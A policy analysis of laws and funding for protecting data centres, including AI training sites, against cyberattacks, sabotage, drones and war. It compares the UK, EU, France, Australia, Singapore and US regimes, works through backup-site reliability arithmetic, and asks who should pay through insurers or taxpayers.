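Designation did not set a minimum standard. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper from March 2026, acknowledged that data centres still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience, and that this left the industry exposed. Ministers had probably never expected designation to be enough, since an earlier consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Protecting enhancing security and resilience UK data infrastructure*, had already proposed a legal framework.

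The policy paper's main example of the danger is a failure during a heatwave in July 2022. Two data centres serving a health service trust went down, and three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems. The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. The incident happened before designation, so it can't show whether the status works, but the status would not have required either site to install better cooling.

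#### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill would add the missing duties by requiring operators above the size thresholds to manage risks to their systems, limit the effects of incidents and report serious ones, including near misses. Ofcom could inspect sites, interview staff and fine operators, with daily fines for continuing breaches. Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that penalties could be higher than the EU's.

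The bill would exempt data centres that are run by the intelligence agencies or handle secret government data. Microsoft has raised the concern that cloud companies, which already have duties under the existing rules, could face a second set for the buildings behind the same service. It wants the bill to exclude such sites from the data centre category, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That would avoid duplication, but the cloud rules would then need to cover the buildings as thoroughly as the data centre rules do.

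The bill was close to becoming law on November 24, 2026. The House of Commons was still considering amendments from the House of Lords that day and rejected one by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill received Royal Assent, the final step, by early December. Even after Royal Assent, the duties would depend on further regulations. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, did not expect the duties to have much effect until around 2028.

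That timetable matters because Britain is building quickly. According to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, 2026), the country has about 2 gigawatts of capacity, and the government estimates it will need about 6 by 2030. Companies could therefore design much of the new capacity before they know the detailed rules, and changing a building usually costs more once it is finished than at the planning stage.

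In November, a House of Lords committee said the bill would provide a useful baseline but was limited in scope, and it asked ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules (Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). NCC Group also questioned whether the requirements would produce "measurable improvements", according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. The company sells security services, but its question is a good one. Ofcom could start to answer it by publishing the number and length of serious outages once operators have to report them.

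### The European Union

The EU has two relevant directives, both from 2022. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience directive covers dangers such as sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. The second exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties, so protecting data centres from physical attack falls mainly under NIS2, which requires operators to protect their computers' physical surroundings as well as their networks.

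The resilience directive still helps data centres indirectly because it covers their power and water suppliers. Those suppliers must prepare for physical attacks and can ask the authorities for background checks on people in sensitive jobs.

In October 2024, the European Commission added detailed requirements under NIS2 for data centre and cloud providers. These providers must control who enters their buildings, prepare for power failures and fires, and check employees' backgrounds where the job calls for it. The background check requirement goes further than any general US federal rule for data centres, but it is much less strict than the government clearances that some security experts want for AI researchers.

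#### Slow adoption

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries have been late to pass them. The deadline for NIS2 was October 2024, and the next month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to adopt it fully.

The delay has been long in France. The National Assembly approved a bill covering both directives on November 17, 2026, by 464 votes to 64, but members of both houses still had to agree on a final text, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The government expects the law to apply to more than 18,000 companies in 18 sectors. A company that suffers a major incident would have to send an alert within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The most important companies could face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of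 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Inspections by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, would increase gradually over two years. Even if the law takes effect soon, full enforcement would probably not begin until late 2028 or early 2029, about four years after the EU's deadline. The Commission is already trying to amend NIS2 to simplify compliance, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

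#### Evidence of an effect

It is too early to judge NIS2 by the number of outages or breaches. Experience with the EU's previous directive, from 2016, suggests results will vary by country. Member states had to identify their own essential operators, and a Commission review in 2019 found that one country had named 20 and another more than 10,000. NIS2 reduces this problem by using company size as the main test.

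ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in 2024 that the organisations it surveyed in sectors covered by NIS2 spent 9% of their technology budgets on security, about two percentage points more than a year earlier. The approaching rules may have contributed to the increase, but so may the growing number of attacks. Higher spending also does not show that the organisations became harder to attack.

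### Australia and Singapore

Australia has one of the broadest systems. In 2021 Parliament extended the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act from four sectors to eleven, including data storage or processing. Companies in this sector must tell the government who owns and controls their critical assets. They have 12 hours to report a cyber incident that seriously disrupts an essential service, and 72 hours to report one with smaller effects.

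The company must also write a programme for managing dangers from cyberattacks, staff, suppliers, and physical or natural hazards. It has to identify workers who could do serious damage, and give them access to critical parts of the business only if it considers them suitable. It can use a government service to check their backgrounds. The board must approve an annual report on the programme, which makes it harder for directors to leave security to the technology department.

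As a last resort in a serious incident, the government can also order a company to act or send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. In 2022 hackers stole data on millions of customers from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister and the first to need these powers, said the following February that the law had been "bloody useless" during an actual incident.

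O'Neil complained mainly that the powers helped the government stop an attack but not deal with its consequences, such as stolen identity documents. In 2024 Parliament widened the powers to cover the effects of an incident and hazards other than cyberattacks. It also let the regulator order a company to fix a seriously deficient risk programme, and made clear that the act covers systems in which other critical companies store important data.

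The episode is evidence about the government's emergency powers, but not about whether the duties on companies prevent attacks. There appear to be no public figures comparing outages or breaches at Australian data centres before and after 2021. Companies send their annual reports to the regulator but don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't easily make the comparison.

In October 2026 Singapore's parliament passed a law that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to hold a licence, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator can fine an operator up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore for breaking rules on security and resilience. Operators may also face action if they fail to deliver promised economic benefits. Licensing gives the government more leverage than designation alone, but the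 condition on economic benefits shows that the government can also use that leverage for goals other than security.

### American election infrastructure

Jeh Johnson, then the homeland security secretary, designated election systems as critical infrastructure on January 6, 2017, after Russian hackers had probed state election systems. He made them a subsector of government facilities, which gave them their own industry and government councils without adding a new sector to the national list. A president could likewise make AI a subsector of information technology.

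State officials were suspicious at first. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, passed a resolution opposing the designation because it feared federal interference. Johnson had said that participation would be voluntary and that the designation gave the federal government no power to regulate elections, and the department kept to that in the following years.

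Cooperation then improved considerably. DHS had taken until September 2017 to tell 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted them in 2016. An information sharing and analysis centre for elections opened in early 2018, and all 50 states had joined by that year's midterms. DHS also offered states and counties free scans for weaknesses in their networks, and sponsored security clearances so that senior election officials could see classified warnings.

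#### What auditors found

Auditors have examined the election designation more closely than the others, although they mostly measured the help CISA gave rather than its results. In February 2020 the GAO reported that officials in seven of the eight states it contacted were very satisfied with CISA's election work, but that CISA had not yet finished its plans for that year's elections.

In October 2020, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that coordination had improved but that CISA still had work to do on physical security, terrorism and targeted violence. Many election workers received threats after the election, and in 2021 the Justice Department set up a task force to prosecute the people responsible. It did not need a designation to do this, and prosecutors would not need one to act on threats against AI staff.

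American intelligence agencies found no sign that any foreign government had tried to alter votes or other technical parts of the 2020 election. This is weak evidence that designation worked, because it suggests nobody seriously tested the defences. Congress had also given states $805 million in election grants in 2018 and 2019, and many had replaced paperless voting machines with ones that leave a paper record. No study appears to have separated the effect of designation from the effects of these changes.

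The help was also easy to remove. In early 2025 DHS stopped funding the elections centre and cut back CISA's election work, although the designation remained in place. Support for an AI sector created by presidential order could be cut just as easily.

The benefits might also be smaller for AI companies. Many county election offices have only a few employees and no security specialist, so they learn more from a free scan than OpenAI or Google would. The companies would gain more from secret intelligence about foreign hackers, which they cannot buy.

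### Whether the United States could deliver

Election officials benefited because CISA had staff to send and a working system for exchanging warnings. In 2026 the agency is rebuilding both.

#### CISA's staff

CISA lost about a third of its workforce under the second Trump administration. MeriTalk attributes the loss to layoffs and people leaving during a 76-day DHS shutdown. In June 2026 the agency began recruiting for 329 posts it considered essential, and later that month Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, raised the goal to about 600. Hiring has been slow, with some 250 recruits waiting for security clearances in September, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*.

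If CISA started with about 3,300 employees, it lost roughly 1,100, and 600 recruits would replace a little over half of those. Mullin told Congress in June that the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". Taken literally, it would need about 4,400 people, a third more than it had before the cuts. Mullin may have been speaking loosely, but the remark suggests that CISA would struggle to serve a large new industry even after the current hiring.

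Hiring more staff would solve only part of the problem, because new recruits need time to learn how a power grid or a cloud region works and to earn the trust of the people who run it. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has named regional field workers as one of the hiring priorities. Hiring them would help data centres in particular, since they carry out the agency's site visits.

#### The incident-reporting rule

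CISA has also fallen behind on its rule for reporting cyber incidents. Congress ordered the rule in 2022 and set a deadline of October 2025. CISA missed that date and a later target of May 2026, partly because it wanted to simplify the rule after many companies complained, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). More than 1,200 people took part in public meetings on the rule in June, and CISA then missed the September target as well.

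CISA sent the final version of the CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has improved its voluntary reporting form, which now asks whether an insider was involved. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

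The 2024 proposal would require companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Europe requires a first alert within 24 hours, and Australia requires companies to report the worst incidents within 12. A very short deadline gives other companies an earlier warning, but the first report may be wrong or nearly empty.

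The rule could do more to protect model weights than designation would. It defines an incident partly by harm to the confidentiality of information, so a major theft of weights would probably count even if the model kept running. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that CISA would gain subpoena power and the government could enforce the rule in court.

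The American Security Project says that the authorities and the public rarely learn of physical break-ins at data centres because nobody has to report them. A reporting rule written for cyber incidents would probably still leave most break-ins unreported, unless the intruder also got into a computer system.

#### Councils and legal protection

*CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September, two months after ANCHOR-CI launched, CISA was still setting up the new councils for government and industry. It is therefore too soon to say whether companies will speak as openly in them as they did in the old council.

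The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, over the warnings they share, still has no long-term renewal. The latest short extension expires on December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

A long extension of the information-sharing law has support in both parties, but not from Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Paul criticises that agency for its past efforts to influence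 what people could post online.

The House has tried another route, using its version of the annual defence bill to extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In November, thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version by then, because a July vote to start debate had failed, 50 to 46.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about threats, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed very much despite the uncertainty over the law. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were new to sharing from starting or expanding. Many AI companies are new to sharing. He also thought the law could serve them better if Congress updated its definitions to include distillation attacks, although much of what AI companies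 need to share may already fit the existing wording.

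## Which protective measures work, and who should pay

Whatever a data centre's legal status, its owner has to choose which attacks to prepare for, because each of the usual measures works against only some attacks.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and cameras | Intruders and vandals | Drones, missiles, cyberattacks, staff with valid access |
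| Drone detection and jamming | Small commercial drones | Missiles, large military drones |
| Isolated power and cooling controls | Remote tampering | Physical damage, loss of the utility's power or water |
| Supplier checks | Equipment with hidden access for a foreign state | Accidental flaws in trusted products |
| Spare systems at the same site | Breakdown of one system | Anything that shuts the whole site |
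| A distant second site | Loss of one site from any cause | An attack on both sites, or a flaw they share |

None of these is mainly a defence against the theft of model weights.

### Guards, controls and suppliers

Ordinary site security is cheap compared with the data centres it protects. Staffing ten guard posts around the clock takes at least 42 full-time guards. Assuming each guard costs $100,000 a year, the total is $4.2 million a year. Encor Advisors' *How Much Does a Data Center Cost?*, a price guide for Canadian buyers, puts a fully equipped AI data centre at $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, so a 1-gigawatt campus would cost $30 billion to $40 billion.

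Fences do not stop an attack from the air, and Kahn noted that cooling units and generators often stand outside the server halls. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends shielding or moving exposed equipment. This is probably easier at the design stage than in a finished building.

Attackers may also reach the cooling system through its software. In October 2026, according to WilmerHale, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the affected shops to throw food away. A data centre's owner can reduce this risk by keeping building controls on their own network and turning off suppliers' remote access by default. These steps mostly take staff time, though there seems to be no good public estimate of their cost. They do not protect the local utilities. In 2023, Iranian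 hackers forced a Pennsylvania water authority to switch a system to manual operation, according to the American Security Project.

Supplier checks deal with a slower kind of attack, in which a foreign state gains access through equipment the owner has bought. The American Security Project says control equipment for power, cooling and fire suppression comes from a few vendors with opaque supply chains, and that American companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling technology from China. WilmerHale advises developers to find out who designs, builds and updates each critical system before ordering it. These checks are probably affordable. Avoiding Chinese parts altogether could cost much more and delay construction, but neither source gives a figure.

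### Who may stop a drone

As of early December 2026, a company generally may not jam, seize or shoot down a drone over its own US data centre. Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act* warns that interfering with a drone in flight remains a federal crime for private parties.

Even detecting drones is legally uncertain for private owners. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), the bill that Senator Cotton and Representative Van Epps proposed, states in its findings that private owners lack clear authority to detect and track drones independently. The Justice Department has concluded that most detection tools do not break wiretapping laws, according to FedScoop's *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*. Its reasoning might also help private owners, but the opinion was for law enforcement.

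Two groups of officials can act:

- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy already had authority to respond to drones, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), but lacked the resources to deal with the whole threat.
- Since July 1, 2026, state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies can stop drones if their officers have trained in person at an FBI centre. Congress allowed this in the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025. An FCC summary says the law covers credible threats to people, facilities and assets as well as critical infrastructure, so a data centre probably does not need designation to benefit.

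The procedure for police to stop drones is slow. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) says an agency must notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation and submit a plan at least seven days before. These deadlines suit scheduled events, such as football matches, better than the unexpected arrival of a drone over a data centre. A data centre would probably need trained police stationed nearby under a plan they had already filed.

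Five federal departments signed another agreement in November on testing and deploying counter-drone systems. They did not publish it, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), and the press release focused on work among federal agencies rather than powers for private owners. Cotton's bill would give owners those powers at high-risk sites, which must include nuclear plants and key substations. CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* reports that it would also authorise $250 million over five years for equipment. If 500 sites shared the money equally, each would get $100,000 a year.

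A French law passed in August lets approved operators of critical infrastructure jam and shoot down drones near designated sites, according to The Straits Times' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). The article also raises the question of who would be liable if a falling drone injured people or damaged property. The same question would arise at American data centres close to homes.

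Such systems would do little to stop cruise missiles or a large wave of military drones. Stopping those requires air defences, which only governments operate, but some Iranian drones got through the Gulf states' defences in 2026.

### Spare capacity and distance

A backup is useful only if it survives the event that disables the original. Engineers call a fully duplicated system "2N", where N is the capacity the service needs. The American Security Project describes this as a second set of power, cooling and AI hardware.

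Suppose a service runs from one site, where equipment breakdowns stop it 1% of the time and fires, floods or similar accidents shut the whole site another 0.1% of the time. The service is then unavailable about 1.1% of the time, or 96 hours a year. Adding a second set of equipment at the same site cuts this to 0.11%, or about 10 hours, because both sets are broken only 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, but a fire or flood still shuts the whole site. Using two distant sites that can each carry the full load cuts it to 1.1% × 1.1% = 0.012%, or about one hour a year.

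Now suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that an enemy attacks every site the service uses. Each attack has a 50% chance of disabling its target for six months. The figures are invented, except for the building costs, which use Encor's price range.

| Design | Building cost | Hours a year lost to accidents | Chance that an attack stops the service | Average hours a year lost to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
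| One site | $3–4 billion | 96 | 50% | 44 |
| One duplicated site (2N) | $6–8 billion | 10 | 50% | 44 |
| Two distant full-size sites | $6–8 billion | 1 | 25% | 22 |
| Three distant half-size sites | $4.5–6 billion | 3 | 50% | 44 |

Adding a distant site cuts the time lost to accidents by 99% but the time lost to attacks by only half. Duplicating equipment at the same site doesn't protect against an attack that disables the whole site. Three half-size sites are a cheap defence against accidents, since any two can carry the load. But an enemy that attacks all three has a 50% chance of disabling at least two, so the service is no safer from attack than at one site.

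The usual arithmetic is wrong for coordinated attacks because it treats failures at the two sites as independent. The chance of losing both is the chance of losing the first multiplied by the chance of losing the second given that the first has failed. With unrelated accidents, the chance of losing the second stays at 1.1%. In a coordinated attack it rises to 50%, because the same enemy is attacking both sites. If both use the same control software and the enemy has found a flaw in it, the chance could approach 100%, and the second site would add almost no protection. WilmerHale tells owners to look for shared weaknesses, including a common vendor, substation, fibre route or water source.

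Distance therefore helps most when it puts the second site out of the attacker's reach. If an attack on that site had only a 5% chance of success, the chance of losing both sites would fall to 2.5%, and the average time lost to attacks would fall to about two hours a year. For the same reason, Amazon's Gulf customers did better by moving to distant regions than by relying on a neighbouring zone.

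A company also has to secure the spare capacity in advance, because only about 1% of data centre space is available, according to the American Security Project. It can recover some of the cost by running experiments at the second site and stopping them in an emergency.

### Why a training run is harder to move

A developer can send users' requests to any site with spare capacity, but a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips because the chips must repeatedly combine their results.

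A developer should store a second copy of its training data in advance, because the data would take much longer to move than a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a training run's progress. A 20-terabyte checkpoint would take about 27 minutes to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. The training data might take up 10 petabytes, which would take more than nine days on the same link.

Splitting a training run between two sites is harder. If the sites had to exchange 2 terabytes of updates after each step, each exchange would take 160 seconds over that link, and the chips might spend most of their time waiting. Developers can buy faster links or have the sites exchange updates less often, but less frequent exchanges can make training less efficient.

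Lee (2025) reported in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that developers were building new training sites in remote areas near power plants, while sites that serve users could be closer to cities. A developer is unlikely to find an empty replacement for a training campus nearby, and keeping a 1-gigawatt duplicate idle would tie up $30 billion or more. For most training runs, it makes more sense to accept a delay, keep distant copies of the model and data, and agree in advance to rent chips from another company.

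### The $2 billion and $500 billion estimates

The American Security Project says the United States needs at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030, and at least $500 billion more for AI computing. It presents both as additions to current projections, but its sources do not support either figure.

The larger number comes from Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), which estimates that building enough data centres to meet expected demand would cost about $500 billion a year. At that rate, the total from 2026 to 2030 would be $2.5 trillion. These figures cover ordinary growth and exclude the extra cost of backup capacity.

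The report cites Encor's price guide for the $2 billion figure. The guide does not include that total or a separate price for security, although Encor may have revised it since. The American Security Project does not show how it calculated the figure.

At Encor's prices, $500 billion would buy between 12.5 and 17 gigawatts of fully equipped capacity. The report does not estimate how much computing the country's essential services need in an emergency, so it is unclear whether that is too much or too little. The $2 billion, divided among the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks, some of which are outside the United States, comes to about $20 million each. That would pay for the ten guard posts in the earlier example for nearly five years, with nothing left for cyber defence. The $2 billion would be a useful start on basic security, but it could not pay for air defence at many sites.

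### American-owned sites abroad

A data centre's host government is responsible for defending it, regardless of who owns it. American forces may help, but the United States has no defined duty to protect these sites, and the American Security Project found no framework that establishes who is liable if an attack disrupts them.

Much therefore depends on alliances. OpenAI's Stargate programme has active or planned sites in Norway and Japan, and the United States has defence treaties with both countries. Those treaties cover armed attacks on Norwegian and Japanese territory, so they could apply to a missile strike on a data centre there. They do not guarantee interceptors at the site, and they are much harder to apply to untraceable sabotage.

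The American Security Project argues that the US government has its own reason to care, because countries might turn to Chinese suppliers if American data centres attract attacks. This is a stronger argument for helping allies with air defence than for giving each company a guarantee.

A Pentagon study due in December 2026 is unlikely to settle the matter. Senators had pressed for a new plan to deter hackers from attacking critical infrastructure, according to Defense One's *SASC to Pentagon* (2025). Section 1543 of the 2026 defence act then required a study of how to raise the cost of cyberattacks on *defence* critical infrastructure and reduce the incentives for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An AFCEA article suggests that the study covers all kinds of military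 response, but it appears to exclude drone strikes on commercial data centres. By December 5 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had delivered the study, though it could do so in secret.

### Who should pay

#### Companies and customers

Owners already pay for ordinary security, and there is a strong case that they should continue to. Even the American Security Project's $2 billion is only 0.4% of the $500 billion that it says has already gone into new American AI data centres. An article on Mondaq says owners cannot use leases to pass the risks of power and cooling failures to tenants, because keeping the building running is the owner's job.

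Customers vary widely in how much they need distant backups. A hospital may need a second region ready at all times, while a company that makes holiday videos can wait. Charging more for backup lets customers choose, but it works badly when they cannot see whether their supplier's sites share a weak point. A hospital might pay for two sites without knowing that both depend on the same substation. If it failed, patients would suffer from a choice they had no part in, which is a good reason to set minimum standards for essential services.

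#### Insurers

Insurance spreads the cost of rare disasters, but standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies typically exclude war. Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* describes a Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the Iran war and was insured against terrorism and sabotage, but lacked the extra policy that explicitly covers war. A data centre with similar insurance might be able to claim for arson by a lone extremist but not for an attack by a foreign army.

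Cyberattacks make it harder to decide who pays. If hackers damage a cooling system, the owner's cyber insurer and property insurer might each say the other should pay. Some policies also exclude state-backed attacks, so a claim may depend on what counts as proof that a government was involved. WilmerHale advises owners to check these terms before an incident.

The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose from well under 1% of a property's value in peacetime to between 6% and 8% in the second month of the war. At that rate, insuring a $30 billion campus would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, about as much as the American Security Project wants for all the extra defences in the United States. Insurers are unlikely to sell a policy that large. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business newspaper, reported in December, citing the Financial Times, that a project that could get $250 million of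 war cover a year earlier was struggling to find more than $50 million.

The same article shows companies disagreeing over who should pay. The French bank Natixis required the developer of two Saudi data centres used by Google to buy insurance against political violence as part of a refinancing. The bank also tried to widen a contract clause on events outside the parties' control, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, refused. The change would presumably have put more of the risk on Alphabet. A Saudi state insurer provided the main cover and passed the risk on to London reinsurers.

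Insurers are also uneasy about data centres outside war zones. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) lists sceptical insurers among developers' latest difficulties. One reason may be that risks are concentrated. Research described in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) found that exposure to natural disasters, war and liability was clustering in ways that individual insurance programmes miss.

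#### Taxpayers

The best argument for public money is that defending a country against foreign armies is a government's job, and that an attack on a data centre can hurt many people who have no contract with its owner. The main objection is that the public would be subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Subsidy could not pay for the computing in any case, since it costs $500 billion a year, which Bain considered far beyond any imaginable government support.

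Governments can limit the subsidy by paying only for the protection they need as customers. The 2026 defence act directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for buying certain AI systems. If the military wants a model to keep working during a war, it can require a distant backup in the contract and pay for it. Taxpayers would then pay for a specific service rather than the company's general security.

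Congress could also share the risk of very large losses. It did this for terrorism in 2002, after insurers began excluding it following the September 11 attacks. A similar scheme for war damage would make data centres easier to finance, but it could encourage companies to build in dangerous places, since the public would bear part of the loss. Premiums that reflect the danger of each location would reduce that problem, as would requiring owners to keep copies of essential data elsewhere. Sites abroad would need the strictest terms, because Congress would be insuring buildings that another government has to defend.
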